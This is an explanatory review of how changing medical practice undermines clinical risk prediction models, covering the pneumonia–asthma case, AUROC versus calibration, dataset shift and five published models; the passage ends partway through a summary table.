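# Clinical risk prediction models under changing medical practice: reliability and published examples

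## What a clinical risk model predicts and how hospitals use it

A clinical risk model uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of a future event, such as death, an infection or a move to intensive care. Hospitals use the estimates to decide which patients to watch closely, treat early or send home. Models range from short scoring sheets that a nurse can add up by hand to machine-learning programs that run inside the electronic health record and take in thousands of items per patient. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists deterioration, complications, hospitalisation and death among the events that developers now try to predict, and notes that complex models have not consistently outperformed well-specified statistical ones.

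Nearly all clinical risk models are fitted to past records, which reflect both how ill the patients were and what clinicians did about it. When treatment, testing or record-keeping changes, a model fitted to the old records can become inaccurate even if the patients are no different. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) gives a formal argument for this concern and opens with the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia.

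### From the record to the bedside

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation when a nurse records a fast heart rate and fast breathing. The hospital's software combines these with her age, diagnoses, drugs and the previous day's blood results, and the model estimates a 12% probability that she will die or need intensive care within a day. This is above the hospital's alert threshold, the probability at which the software notifies someone, which is set at 10%. The software therefore notifies a rapid-response nurse, who examines her and calls a doctor, and the doctor orders more blood tests and starts antibiotics. She recovers, but nobody can tell from her record whether she would have recovered anyway.

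The recorded items that go into the model are its features. The label is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict, here death or an intensive care admission within a day. Supervised learning means fitting a model to past cases whose outcomes are known, so that it predicts the outcome from the recorded data. In logistic regression, the standard statistical method, the fitted model has the form

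$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

where the *x*'s are the features and the *b*'s are weights, which the fitting procedure chooses so that the probabilities agree with past outcomes as closely as possible. A sum of −2.2 gives a probability of 10%. A feature that adds 1 to that sum raises the probability to about 23%, and a feature with a negative weight lowers it. Neural networks and tree-based methods replace the weighted sum with something more flexible, but they too look for whatever predicts the label. As Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, point out, the algorithm has no way to tell a pattern of disease from a pattern of hospital routine.

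### Measuring a model

A model's performance is usually summarised by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a random patient who has the event a higher score than a random patient who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the new predictions would advise even women at extreme risk against the more extensive operation.

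Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, is the measure that reveals such a fault. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the event.

Choosing the threshold is a medical decision, because it sets how many false alarms the hospital will accept for each true one. At a threshold *t*, the limit is (1 − *t*)/*t*. Doctors often use 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, which means accepting up to 19 false alarms per true one at 5% and up to 1.5 at 40%.

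When events are rare, this trade-off is much worse than a good AUROC suggests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hospital patients will deteriorate in the next day. This rate is realistic, since *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts deterioration at about 0.02 per patient-day. Suppose also that the model's AUROC is 0.88 and the hospital picks a threshold that catches 16 of the 20. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that threshold also flags about a fifth of the patients who will not deteriorate.

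| | Will deteriorate | Will not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event, is 16 out of 212, or 7.5%. Raising the threshold until only 5% of the stable patients set off an alert cuts the false alarms to 49, but the model then catches only about 10 of the 20 patients who deteriorate, and the positive predictive value rises only to 17%. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate instead of 20, the original threshold would flag 160 of them along with 160 stable patients. The positive predictive value would then be 50%, although the AUROC is 0.88 in all three cases.

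*Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* compared several bedside scores at different alert thresholds. The best score at each threshold found 78.1% of cases when one alert in twenty was correct, and 41.5% when one in ten was correct.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues conclude that AUROC is misleading for early warning scores. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that it is misleading, because it properly describes how a model ranks patients, but they add that no AUROC value makes a model useful. Both groups agree that AUROC is not enough to judge a model's practical usefulness, and a hospital needs other measures to know how many alerts its nurses will get. Even so, most developers have reported AUROC first, according to the scoping review *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*.

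### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known case of clinical practice distorting a risk model comes from a mid-1990s project that aimed to save money by finding pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight kinds of model to the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died. The eight models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

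All of those patients were treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this and stated the assumption they needed, that a patient very unlikely to die if treated in hospital would also be very unlikely to die if treated at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, had stated the same reservation about the same records. Better data would have required randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, which Cooper and colleagues considered unethical because some very sick people would have been treated at home.

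The assumption fails for asthma. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, who had worked on the original project, Lou and colleagues (2015) reported that one of the 1990s methods, a program that learned if-then rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. They attributed this to doctors usually sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule accurately described the records, but using it to decide whom to send home would have selected people at much higher risk without hospital care.

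The team never used its neural networks on patients, though they were its most accurate models. The rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the networks surely had too, and nobody could inspect them for similar patterns. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct that by hand by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted the 14,199 records again, using a type of model that lets doctors view each term as a graph. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and the researchers suspect the same cause.

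The pattern is well established, but the explanation is less certain because the study's 46 variables include no record of intensive care or treatment, so the data cannot test it. In a lecture, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that, among people with severe sepsis, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. All of them were already in intensive care, so admission cannot explain the gap. This study covered a different disease and only 125 patients with stable asthma, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole effect to intensive care.

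Lasko and colleagues think that even the 2015 paper drew the wrong lesson. In their view, the model estimated how likely a patient is to survive with usual inpatient care, because that was what its developers had data for, while its intended users wanted to know how likely the patient is to survive if sent home. Usual-care risk is the chance of the event if clinicians treat the patient as they treated similar patients in the training data. Untreated risk is the chance of the event if they withhold a specified treatment, in this case inpatient care. An insurer wants the usual-care risk, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs the untreated risk. Caruana (2022) makes a similar point in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, where he says the pneumonia model is good for insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. Lasko and colleagues probably have the better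 explanation of the problem, though, because hand-editing corrects only the weights that look odd to a doctor, and the other weights were also learned from patients treated in hospital.

### Four routes from practice into a model

In the asthma case, medical practice affected the model because treatment changed which patients died. Practice can also affect a model through its label, its features, and the choice of what to measure.

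Many labels record a clinician's decision. Whether a patient goes to intensive care depends on how ill she is, whether a bed is free and who is on duty. Caruana and colleagues' other example was a model of readmission within 30 days, fitted to 195,901 patients. Readmission depends partly on a doctor agreeing to admit the patient, and American hospitals pay a penalty if their readmission rate is abnormally high. The label in the pneumonia study also depended partly on hospital decisions. It counted anyone the hospital had discharged or transferred as alive, including a patient who moved to another hospital and died there the next day. If a hospital opens more intensive care beds or gets stricter about readmissions, the meaning of the label changes even if patients are as ill as before.

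Features often record orders and treatments. An order for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, is a sign that a doctor suspects a heart attack. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model can predict outcomes from such signs. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals, using demographic and provider details and the first day's billing charges, but no test results or vital signs. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the best published models using full records. For readmission, the figures were 0.71 and 0.77. The comparison is rough, because the full-record models came from two hospitals with different patients and because demographic and provider details alone provided much of the predictive signal. Still, it suggests that a model can reach a respectable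 AUROC largely by picking up doctors' own suspicions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how a model can rate a patient as high risk because a doctor ordered a test, even after the result came back normal and the doctor ruled the disease out. And once a hospital routinely orders troponin for every patient with chest pain, the order no longer shows that a doctor suspects a heart attack.

The choice of which test to order, and when, carries information apart from the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied this across 272 types of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count are, on average, more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test done at an unusual hour, presumably because somebody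 was worried enough to order the test then. Sicker people also have more data. Among 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that those with severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

The pneumonia records coded both missing and normal values as zero, so Caruana and colleagues' model predicted lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test. Those patients most likely had lower risk because doctors ordered the test only for people who seemed ill enough to need it. If a hospital starts testing everyone, the model can no longer use a missing result as a sign of lower risk.

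Doctors treat patients after the model's input features are measured and before the outcome label is recorded. If two patients are equally sick, the one treated early is more likely to live, and the fitted model associates the difference with whatever features led to early treatment. Clinicians' choices can be regular enough for this to happen on a large scale. *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022) describes a model that predicted both deaths in intensive care and the treatments each patient would get. Its AUROC was higher for four of the treatments than for death. If a new protocol or a drug shortage changes treatment, patients with the same features as before can have different outcomes.

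### Missed patients and false alarms

Dataset shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. It can come from changes in medical practice, a different mix of diseases, or a laboratory that starts reporting in new units. Lasko and colleagues define a "site" as a place and a time, so a hospital five years later counts as a new site for its own model. The model can also cause dataset shift. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that if a high score prompts doctors to order tests they would not otherwise have ordered, the new records no longer resemble the old. This creates a feedback loop in which a deployed model changes care, which alters the data that people later use to judge or retrain the model.

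When a score is too low, clinicians may withhold care, for example by sending home a patient with asthma and pneumonia. Such errors can be hard to detect afterwards, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in work on harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model predicts poor survival for a group of patients, doctors withhold treatment for that reason, and the patients die. The deaths match the prediction, so a model can have good AUROC and good calibration after a hospital adopts it and still be harming patients.

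Scores that are too high burden staff first. In the ward of 1,000, about twelve alerts in thirteen were false, and each false alert took a nurse away from another patient. Staff who answer that many false alarms start to ignore alerts, which clinicians call alarm fatigue, and a correct alert can then go unanswered.

A shift can cause either error without changing the AUROC. If a change in record-keeping halves every patient's estimate, the ranking stays the same, but the woman on the surgical ward now scores 6% instead of 12% and the nurse gets no message. If it doubles every estimate, patients who would have scored 5% now score 10% and set off the alarm.

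## Five published models and where clinical practice enters each

In one sentence of their 2017 paper, Schulam and Saria cite five clinical prediction papers as examples of the growing use of predictive models in safety-critical fields such as healthcare. They did not test any of the models or say what might go wrong with them, and one of the five papers is their own earlier work. All five are retrospective development studies, in which researchers built a model on existing records and measured its accuracy on other records from the same source. Only the paper on hospital infections reports that a hospital had connected the model to its record system, so the list is better evidence of growing research than of growing use.

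Three of the five models estimate the probability of an event, and the other two forecast a measurement, such as lung capacity or the next potassium result, that a doctor might use to judge risk. Past practice can enter any of them through treatment, the label, features that record what clinicians did, and the choice of what to measure.

### Daily risk of a hospital infection

*Clostridium difficile* is a bacterium that can multiply in the gut after antibiotics have killed the bacteria that normally live there. It causes severe diarrhoea and can be fatal. *Patient Risk Stratification with Time-Varying Parameters* (Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz, 2016) presents a model that estimates at the end of each day how likely an inpatient is to acquire the infection during the stay. A hospital cannot isolate every patient or have a specialist review everyone's antibiotics, so it would use the estimates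 to decide which patients to prioritise.

The data covered adult admissions to a large private American hospital from April 2011 to April 2013. Wiens and colleagues excluded admissions that ended, or produced a positive test, before the end of the third day, because a patient whose infection was found that early probably had it on arrival. They also excluded 59 patients with a positive test in the two weeks before admission. Of the remaining 49,006 admissions, about 1% had a positive test.

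The researchers described each day of each stay by yes-or-no features taken from almost the whole structured record. Of nearly 10,000 features, they kept the 905 that occurred in at least 1% of the training data. The features include 274 for current drugs, 267 for laboratory results, 38 for hospital units and rooms, and 14 for attending doctors.

The model is a logistic regression whose weights change as the stay goes on. Wiens and colleagues divided the stay into six periods (day 1, day 2, day 3, days 4 to 5, days 6 to 9, and day 10 onwards) and gave period *j* the weights

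$$\theta'_j = \theta_0 + \theta_j$$

where $\theta_0$ is common to all periods and $\theta_j$ is an adjustment for that period. The fitting procedure penalises large values of both, so a period departs from the common weights only where the data give good reason. Fitting related problems together in this way is called multitask learning, and it lets every period draw on all the data. On day 1 the strongest predictor was a positive *C. difficile* test in the past year. From day 10 it was the patient's presence on one particular hospital unit.

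A patient's score on any day is the average of the daily estimates so far. Once the score crosses the threshold, the patient counts as high-risk for the rest of the stay, because the researchers assumed that some precaution would then begin. Earlier studies had often compared patients just before a positive test with patients just before discharge. Wiens and colleagues object that these two groups are easy to tell apart, and that nobody on a ward knows which patients are two days from a positive test.

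The model was trained on the first year, which had 258 cases in 24,607 admissions, and tested on the second, which had 242 cases in 24,399. The AUROC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.84). At a threshold that flagged the top tenth of patients (2,440), the model identified 103 of the 242 cases. The positive predictive value was 4%, or about 23 false alarms for each true one. That 4% is still four times the rate among all patients, and might justify a precaution as simple as an antibiotic review. In about half of the 103 cases, the flag came at least a week before the positive test.

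An ordinary logistic regression with one fixed set of weights also reached 0.81. The changing weights helped somewhat with patients who stayed longer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The model is a logistic regression, so its published weights show how much it learned from hospital practice. Being on that one medical unit has a common weight of 0.208, which multiplies the odds of infection by about 1.23 before the adjustment for the period. One attending doctor, whose name the researchers removed, has a weight of 0.109, and a "pharmacy comment" entry in the patient's earlier drug records has 0.104. A normal mean platelet volume, which measures the size of the blood's clotting cells, has 0.118. A normal result is unlikely to be a danger sign in itself, but laboratories usually report this value as part of a blood count, so the feature probably marks patients whose doctors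 had ordered one that day.

Such weights are useful only while the hospital runs as it did when the model was trained. Wiens and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use a model like theirs to find "hot-spots" that need extra cleaning. If extra cleaning reduced infections on the unit with the weight of 0.208, that weight would be too high, and the model would overstate the risk of everyone on the unit until somebody retrained it.

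The label is a positive stool test, and the hospital tested only patients with symptoms. Wiens and colleagues consider the results reliable but accept that a few infected patients may not have been tested. A change in testing could matter more than these missed cases. If the hospital adopted a more sensitive test, or doctors began testing patients with milder symptoms, the number of recorded cases would rise even if no more people fell ill. Some features would also shift, because the model measures a patient's exposure by using the same test results to count infected patients in the unit and the whole hospital.

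Treatment also affects who gets infected. If doctors avoided certain antibiotics in patients who looked vulnerable, fewer of those patients would have become infected, and the model would underestimate the risk for similar patients under ordinary prescribing.

Wiens and colleagues write that patient populations, buildings, protocols, staff and record systems all change, and that they expect the model's performance to decline unless developers keep incorporating the changes. They therefore used temporal validation, testing the model on patients treated later than those in the training data, so the AUROC of 0.81 includes the effect of up to two years of ordinary change. They give no figure for patients from the training year, so the size of that effect is unknown.

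### Blood pressure patterns and death in intensive care

Traces of clinical practice are harder to see in a model whose only input is blood pressure than in the infection model, where they appear in the list of features. In *A Physiological Time Series Dynamics-Based Approach to Patient Monitoring and Outcome Prediction*, Lehman, Adams and colleagues (2015) studied whether the way blood pressure fluctuates during the first day in intensive care helps to predict death. Common intensive care severity scores, such as APACHE and SAPS, typically use only the worst value of each vital sign over 24 hours. Schulam and Saria cite the paper as "Li-wei et al.", mistaking the first author's given name for a surname.

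Their method starts from an autoregressive model, which predicts each minute's blood pressure from the three minutes before it:

$$y_t = a_1y_{t-1} + a_2y_{t-2} + a_3y_{t-3} + \text{noise}$$

The coefficients *a* and the size of the noise determine whether the pressure drifts, oscillates or stays nearly flat. One set of values cannot describe a whole day, so the model switches between 20 sets, called modes, which all patients share. The modes and the times when a patient switches are not known in advance, so the fitting algorithm starts with a guess at the modes, estimates how probable each mode is at every minute, refits the modes to those estimates, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle. A logistic regression then predicts death from the share of the day that each patient spent in each of the ten most common modes.

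The researchers first tested the method on data where they knew the right answer. It identified every pattern in ten simulated recordings. In ten healthy volunteers on a tilting table, it distinguished lying flat from other positions almost perfectly. They then applied it to 453 adults in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital, 67 of whom died there.

This last test used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the patients into ten groups, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been used for testing. The table gives the median AUROC over the ten rounds.

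| Predictor | Death in hospital | Death within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure patterns alone | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| APACHE III alone | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| APACHE III with the patterns | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| APACHE IV alone | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| APACHE IV with the patterns | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The improvement over APACHE III for deaths in hospital was just statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the improvement over the newer APACHE IV was not. Adding the patterns to either score did not improve prediction of deaths within 28 days. Each test group contained only six or seven hospital deaths, so a change in one patient's ranking could noticeably change a group's AUROC. The evidence that the patterns add anything to a good severity score is therefore weak, although two of the modes remained associated with death after the researchers adjusted for APACHE IV.

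Lehman and colleagues suspect that the patterns reflect a mixture of the patient's physiology, the patient's response to treatment, and measurement errors. The modes make this working hypothesis plausible. The most clearly dangerous mode has almost the same coefficients as the most common safe one and differs mainly in its noise variance, which is 0.58 compared with 2.69 in the safe mode. An extra 10% of the day in the dangerous mode was associated with 1.81 times the odds of death, and an extra 10% in the safe mode with 0.59 times, so steadier blood pressure accompanied higher odds of death in this group.

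Treatment can also make blood pressure steadier. Sedatives, mechanical ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure all affect how much it varies, but the model's data included none of these treatments. The model therefore cannot distinguish a patient whose own reflexes have failed from one on a drug infusion that keeps blood pressure steady. If the unit changed its drugs or target pressures, the same mode could be associated with a different risk of death. Lehman and colleagues propose adding records of fluids and drugs in later work. They also suggest that clinicians could use the modes to judge whether a treatment is working, but the study does not show that treatments that restore variability improve survival.

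Clinical practice also affected which patients were in the study, because each needed at least eight hours of continuous readings from a catheter in an artery, and clinicians decide who gets one. Of the 453 patients, 42% were in the unit to recover from heart surgery. As in the pneumonia records, the hospital-death label counts patients who died after leaving as survivors. There were at least 18 of them, since 85 patients died within 28 days but only 67 died in hospital.

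### What a Gaussian process is

The other three papers use Gaussian processes, a method for fitting a curve through irregularly timed measurements and estimating how uncertain the curve is at each point. Autoregressive models need readings at regular intervals, which nurses and laboratories rarely provide. *Sparse Multi-Output Gaussian Processes for Medical Time Series Prediction* (Cheng, Darnell and colleagues, 2017) defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. In practice, this means treating a patient's blood pressure at each moment as an unknown with a bell-shaped distribution and assuming that values at nearby moments are similar.

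Two functions specify the process. The mean function gives the value to expect before any measurement. The covariance function, or kernel, sets how closely the values at two times are related. A common choice is

$$k(t, t') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where σ is the usual spread around the mean and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly the relationship fades with time.

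Suppose a patient's systolic pressure has a mean of 120 and a spread of 15, the length scale is 12 hours, and a nurse records an accurate reading of 140 at noon. The correlation between noon and 6 p.m. is exp(−0.125), or 0.88, so the forecast for 6 p.m. is 120 + 0.88 × 20, about 138, with an uncertainty of about 7 either way. By noon the next day, the correlation has fallen to 0.14, so the forecast is about 123 and the uncertainty is back to almost 15. Each new reading moves the curve towards it, and the method works whether readings are one hour or nine hours apart.

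The mean and the kernel are estimated from past patients, most of whom were treated. If doctors usually treated a blood pressure of 140, part of the fitted return towards 120 is due to the drugs. Unless the model represents treatment separately, its forecast applies to a patient who receives the usual care.

### Lung function in scleroderma

Scleroderma is an autoimmune disease that can damage the skin, lungs, heart and kidneys, and lung disease is a leading cause of death among patients. Some patients lose lung function steadily, while others lose it early and then stabilise. *A Framework for Individualizing Predictions of Disease Trajectories by Exploiting Multi-Resolution Structure* (Schulam and Saria, 2015) describes a model that forecasts each patient's course. The model predicts PFVC, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath as a percentage of the amount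 expected for a similar healthy person.

The forecast is the sum of four parts. The first is a general level based on the patient's sex, race and two antibodies. The second is one of nine typical curves, which the model learns from the data and which represent subgroups of the disease. The third is a straight line specific to the patient, which allows for lasting differences from the subgroup's curve, such as a lifelong smoker's somewhat worse lung function. The fourth is a Gaussian process for temporary deviations, such as those caused by a chest infection. Schulam and Saria set its parameters for deviations of about six points that last around two years.

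At the first visit, the model uses the antibodies and other baseline facts to assign a probability to each of the nine curves. It updates these probabilities with every new measurement. After one year, the model put one 50-year-old woman's probability of a stable course at 57%. Her lung function then dipped, and after the second year the model put her probability of a rapid decline at 21%.

The data were 4,992 measurements from 672 patients in a registry at Johns Hopkins. In tenfold cross-validation with four years of measurements per patient, the new model's average error for the next four years was 5.1 points, against 6.0 for a simpler Gaussian process without subgroups. With only one year of measurements, the new model was slightly better up to year 4 but worse for years 4 to 8, with an error of 10.2 against 9.7. With two years of measurements, it was also better for years 4 to 8, with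 an error of 7.95 against 8.65.

Schulam and Saria also tested how well the model identifies patients who will lose more than 10 points and are therefore candidates for aggressive immunosuppressive drugs. About 7.5% of patients lost that much. The model identified 31% of them, and the simpler one identified 17%. The paper reports "false-positive" rates of 81% and 90%, which are probably the shares of flagged patients who did not decline that much, because a model that flagged 81% of stable patients and only 31% of declining ones would be worse than chance.

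The model contains no information about treatment. According to a footnote, it is meant to forecast the long-term course of an untreated patient. Schulam and Saria argue that this is possible because drugs for scleroderma bring only short-term relief, which the patient-specific part of the model can account for. They add that the model should include any commonly prescribed treatments that change the long-term course.

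This assumption is hard to reconcile with the model's purpose. According to the paper's introduction, good forecasts would let doctors treat high-risk patients early and more aggressively, which is worth doing only if treatment changes the course of the disease. Some of the registry's declining patients had presumably received the same drugs. If the drugs slowed the decline, the nine curves show decline under usual care, and a doctor who reads them as decline without treatment will underestimate how fast untreated patients worsen. If the drugs had no lasting effect, the curves are also right for untreated patients, but the doctor has little reason to treat, unless early treatment works where late treatment does not. Without treatment data, the study cannot distinguish these cases.

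The choice of patients raises a similar difficulty. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, asked whether excluding people who had died, had lung transplants or had too few measurements might have biased the results. Schulam and Saria replied that the registry held 1,200 patients seen within two years of disease onset, and that they had excluded 350 for missing antibody results, 150 for having only one lung measurement and 16 for a transplant. They argued that transplants are rare, and that clinics record antibodies and lung function routinely, so missing values are unrelated to how patients fare. They gave no data in the reply to support this. A patient with only one measurement may have moved away, but may also have died or felt too well to return, which are both related to the outcome.

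### Which ward patients go to intensive care

The scleroderma model assumes that every patient has the disease. *Personalized Risk Scoring for Critical Care Patients* (Alaa, Yoon and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar idea of hidden subgroups to patients on an ordinary ward, where the illness is unknown and the task is to identify who is deteriorating. The study used the records of 6,313 patients admitted to a general medicine floor at a University of California hospital in Los Angeles between 2013 and 2016. The model's inputs are five vital signs, recorded about every four hours, and seven facts known at admission, such as age, sex and whether the patient came from another hospital.

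The method has six steps, four of them carried out in advance:

1. Assume that every patient belongs to one of several hidden classes, and that vital signs behave differently in each class.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to each class, using only stable patients, because they are more numerous and their readings are steadier. Add classes until a further one no longer improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The researchers found four.
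3. Fit a regression that predicts from the admission facts how strongly a patient belongs to each class.
4. Fit a second Gaussian process to each class for deteriorating patients. These models allow the typical readings to change over time, counted relative to the moment of admission to intensive care.
5. For a new patient, compare how well the stable and deteriorating processes in each class explain the readings so far, and turn the comparison into a probability.
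6. Average the four probabilities, giving more weight to the classes that the patient's admission facts point to.

Suppose that 8% of patients deteriorate, and that in one class a patient's readings are three times as likely under the deteriorating process as under the stable one. By Bayes' rule, the patient's risk in that class is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.92), or 21%. If the risk in a second class is 9%, and the two classes have weights of three quarters and one quarter, the patient's score is the weighted average, 18%. Alaa and colleagues recalculated one woman's score as if she were a man transferred from another hospital, with the same vital signs, and the score rose. This analysis, which they call counterfactual, changes the description of the patient but not her treatment, so it does not show what would happen to her under different care.

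In tenfold cross-validation, the model outperformed two scores that hospitals already use, MEWS and the Rothman index. Alaa and colleagues report gains of 16% and 18% but do not specify the measure in the text. Using four classes instead of one raised the AUROC by 5%. At a threshold that caught 40% of the deteriorating patients, it also raised the positive predictive value by 10%.

Clinical practice enters this model mainly through the label. Alaa and colleagues describe the label as the patient's true clinical status, but they recorded whether the patient went to intensive care, as 525 did, or was discharged from the ward. That outcome depends on bed availability and doctors' decisions as well as illness, and a patient who deteriorated but recovered on the ward counts as stable. The researchers want the score to help doctors decide when to admit patients to intensive care, but a model trained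 on this label estimates how closely a patient resembles those whom doctors admitted in the past. If those doctors tended to admit some group too late, the model would tend to raise the alarm too late for the same group.

The timing has the same weakness, because the processes for deteriorating patients measure time relative to intensive care admission and so describe vital signs shortly before doctors acted. If the hospital began transferring patients six hours sooner, they would look healthier at transfer than the model predicts.

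Treatment on the ward also affects the readings. A patient whose oxygen saturation is 95% with an oxygen mask is sicker than one who reaches 95% without it, though their five vital signs are the same. The only treatment among the admission facts, a stem cell transplant, turned out to be the most informative of those facts. Alaa and colleagues expect that hidden classes would help more if the admission facts covered more treatments. They knew of a severity score for septic shock by Dyagilev and Saria that deals with treatment directly and allows for readings cut short by an intervention. They chose a different approach because that score is not personalised and needs experts to rank how ill patients were at different times, which they considered impractical.

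Cross-validation mixed patients from all the years, so the model could be trained on people treated in 2016 and tested on people treated in 2013. It therefore cannot show whether changes in practice affect the model's reliability. Wiens and colleagues warn that such results can mislead, because the training data already include changes that would occur only after a model in use had been trained.

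### Forecasting the next test result

MedGP, the model by Cheng and colleagues, forecasts the next value of 24 measurements (four vital signs and 20 blood tests) rather than predicting an event. It uses each measurement to help forecast the others. If a patient's haemoglobin has just fallen, for example, the red cell count has probably fallen too, even if the laboratory has not measured it since yesterday.

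A single Gaussian process covers all 24. The covariance between measurement *d* at one time and measurement *d′* at another, τ hours apart, is

$$\sum_{q} b_{q,dd'} \exp(-2\pi^2\tau^2 v_q)\cos(2\pi\mu_q\tau)$$

Each term in the sum is a pattern in time that fades at a rate set by $v_q$ and can repeat with a period of $1/\mu_q$ hours. The weight $b_{q,dd'}$ sets how strongly the two measurements share that pattern. A model with five patterns and 24 measurements has 1,114 values to estimate, so the researchers added a penalty that pushes weights to zero unless the data support them. They fitted the model to each past patient separately, grouped similar patterns, and combined them into a starting model for new patients. As results arrive for a new patient, the program adjusts the model using the last 72 hours of data.

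The revised paper covers 8,043 patients. Of these, 7,040 had sepsis, heart failure or tumours and were treated at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, and 1,003 had heart failure and came from a public intensive care database. Cheng and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation to compare MedGP's forecasts with those of several simpler methods. MedGP significantly beat the most basic method, which repeats the patient's last value, on 18 to 20 of the 24 measurements in the three Pennsylvania groups, but on only 14 in the intensive care group. It beat separate Gaussian processes for each measurement on 18 to 22 of the 24. A forerunner of the scleroderma model did better than MedGP on vital signs in the Pennsylvania data but worse on most blood tests.

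Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the missing data are not random, because a doctor orders only those tests that will help with the diagnosis. The patients with sepsis had 96,317 heart rate readings but only 5,733 results for one blood clotting test. The missing data affect the evaluation as well as the model. The researchers could measure errors only where a result existed, so they learned little about how accurate the forecasts are when doctors saw no reason to test.

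Clinical practice also affected the choice of data. Every patient from the Pennsylvania hospitals had at least one result for each of the 24 measurements, and the heart failure patients from the public database had at least five for each. The paper's introduction cites early diagnosis of sepsis as a motive for the work, but the sepsis data come only from the recovery stage because the method assumes that a patient's patterns do not change over time. Cheng and colleagues defined the start of recovery as a transfer to a bed with less intensive nursing. A hospital short of intensive care beds would transfer patients sooner, so its "recovery" data would include sicker people.

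The 24 measurements include no treatments, although treatment changes many of them. Transfusions raise haemoglobin, insulin lowers glucose, and dialysis lowers creatinine and potassium. If a patient's potassium is dangerously low, the model might forecast a normal value for tomorrow. That forecast may be accurate because doctors nearly always give potassium in this situation, but it would be wrong if a doctor relied on it and withheld potassium. Cheng and colleagues do not discuss this problem. It matters little for filling gaps in a record, the task they tested, but much more for their stated plan to help with treatment decisions.

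The model also found a pattern with a period of 24 to 25 hours, which the paper attributes to the body's daily rhythm. That rhythm probably contributes, but hospitals also give meals and drugs and draw blood on a daily schedule, and the model cannot separate the two.

### The five models side by side

None of the five papers measures how a change in treatment policy affected its model. The effects in the last column of the table are inferences from how each model was built. The three papers whose models predict an event do not report calibration on patients outside the training data, so a shift that raised or lowered every estimate could have gone unnoticed.

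| Paper | Prediction | Test | Main result | Effects of practice the authors mention | Further effects inferred from the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiens and colleagues | *C. difficile* infection during the stay | 24,399 admissions in the following year | AUROC 0.81; positive predictive value 4% | Only patients with symptoms had tests; staff, protocols and records change | Weights for a unit and a doctor become outdated; new testing rules alter the label and the exposure features |
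| Lehman and colleagues | Death in hospital | Cross-validation, 453 patients | AUROC 0.70 alone; 0.80 to 0.84 when added to APACHE III | Patterns may partly reflect response to treatment | Drugs may steady blood pressure; deaths after discharge count as survival |
| Schulam and Saria (2015) | Lung function over years | Cross-validation, 672 patients | Error 5.1 points against 6.0, with four years of data | Treatments that change the long-term course would need to be added | Curves may show the usual-care course; exclusions may depend on outcome |
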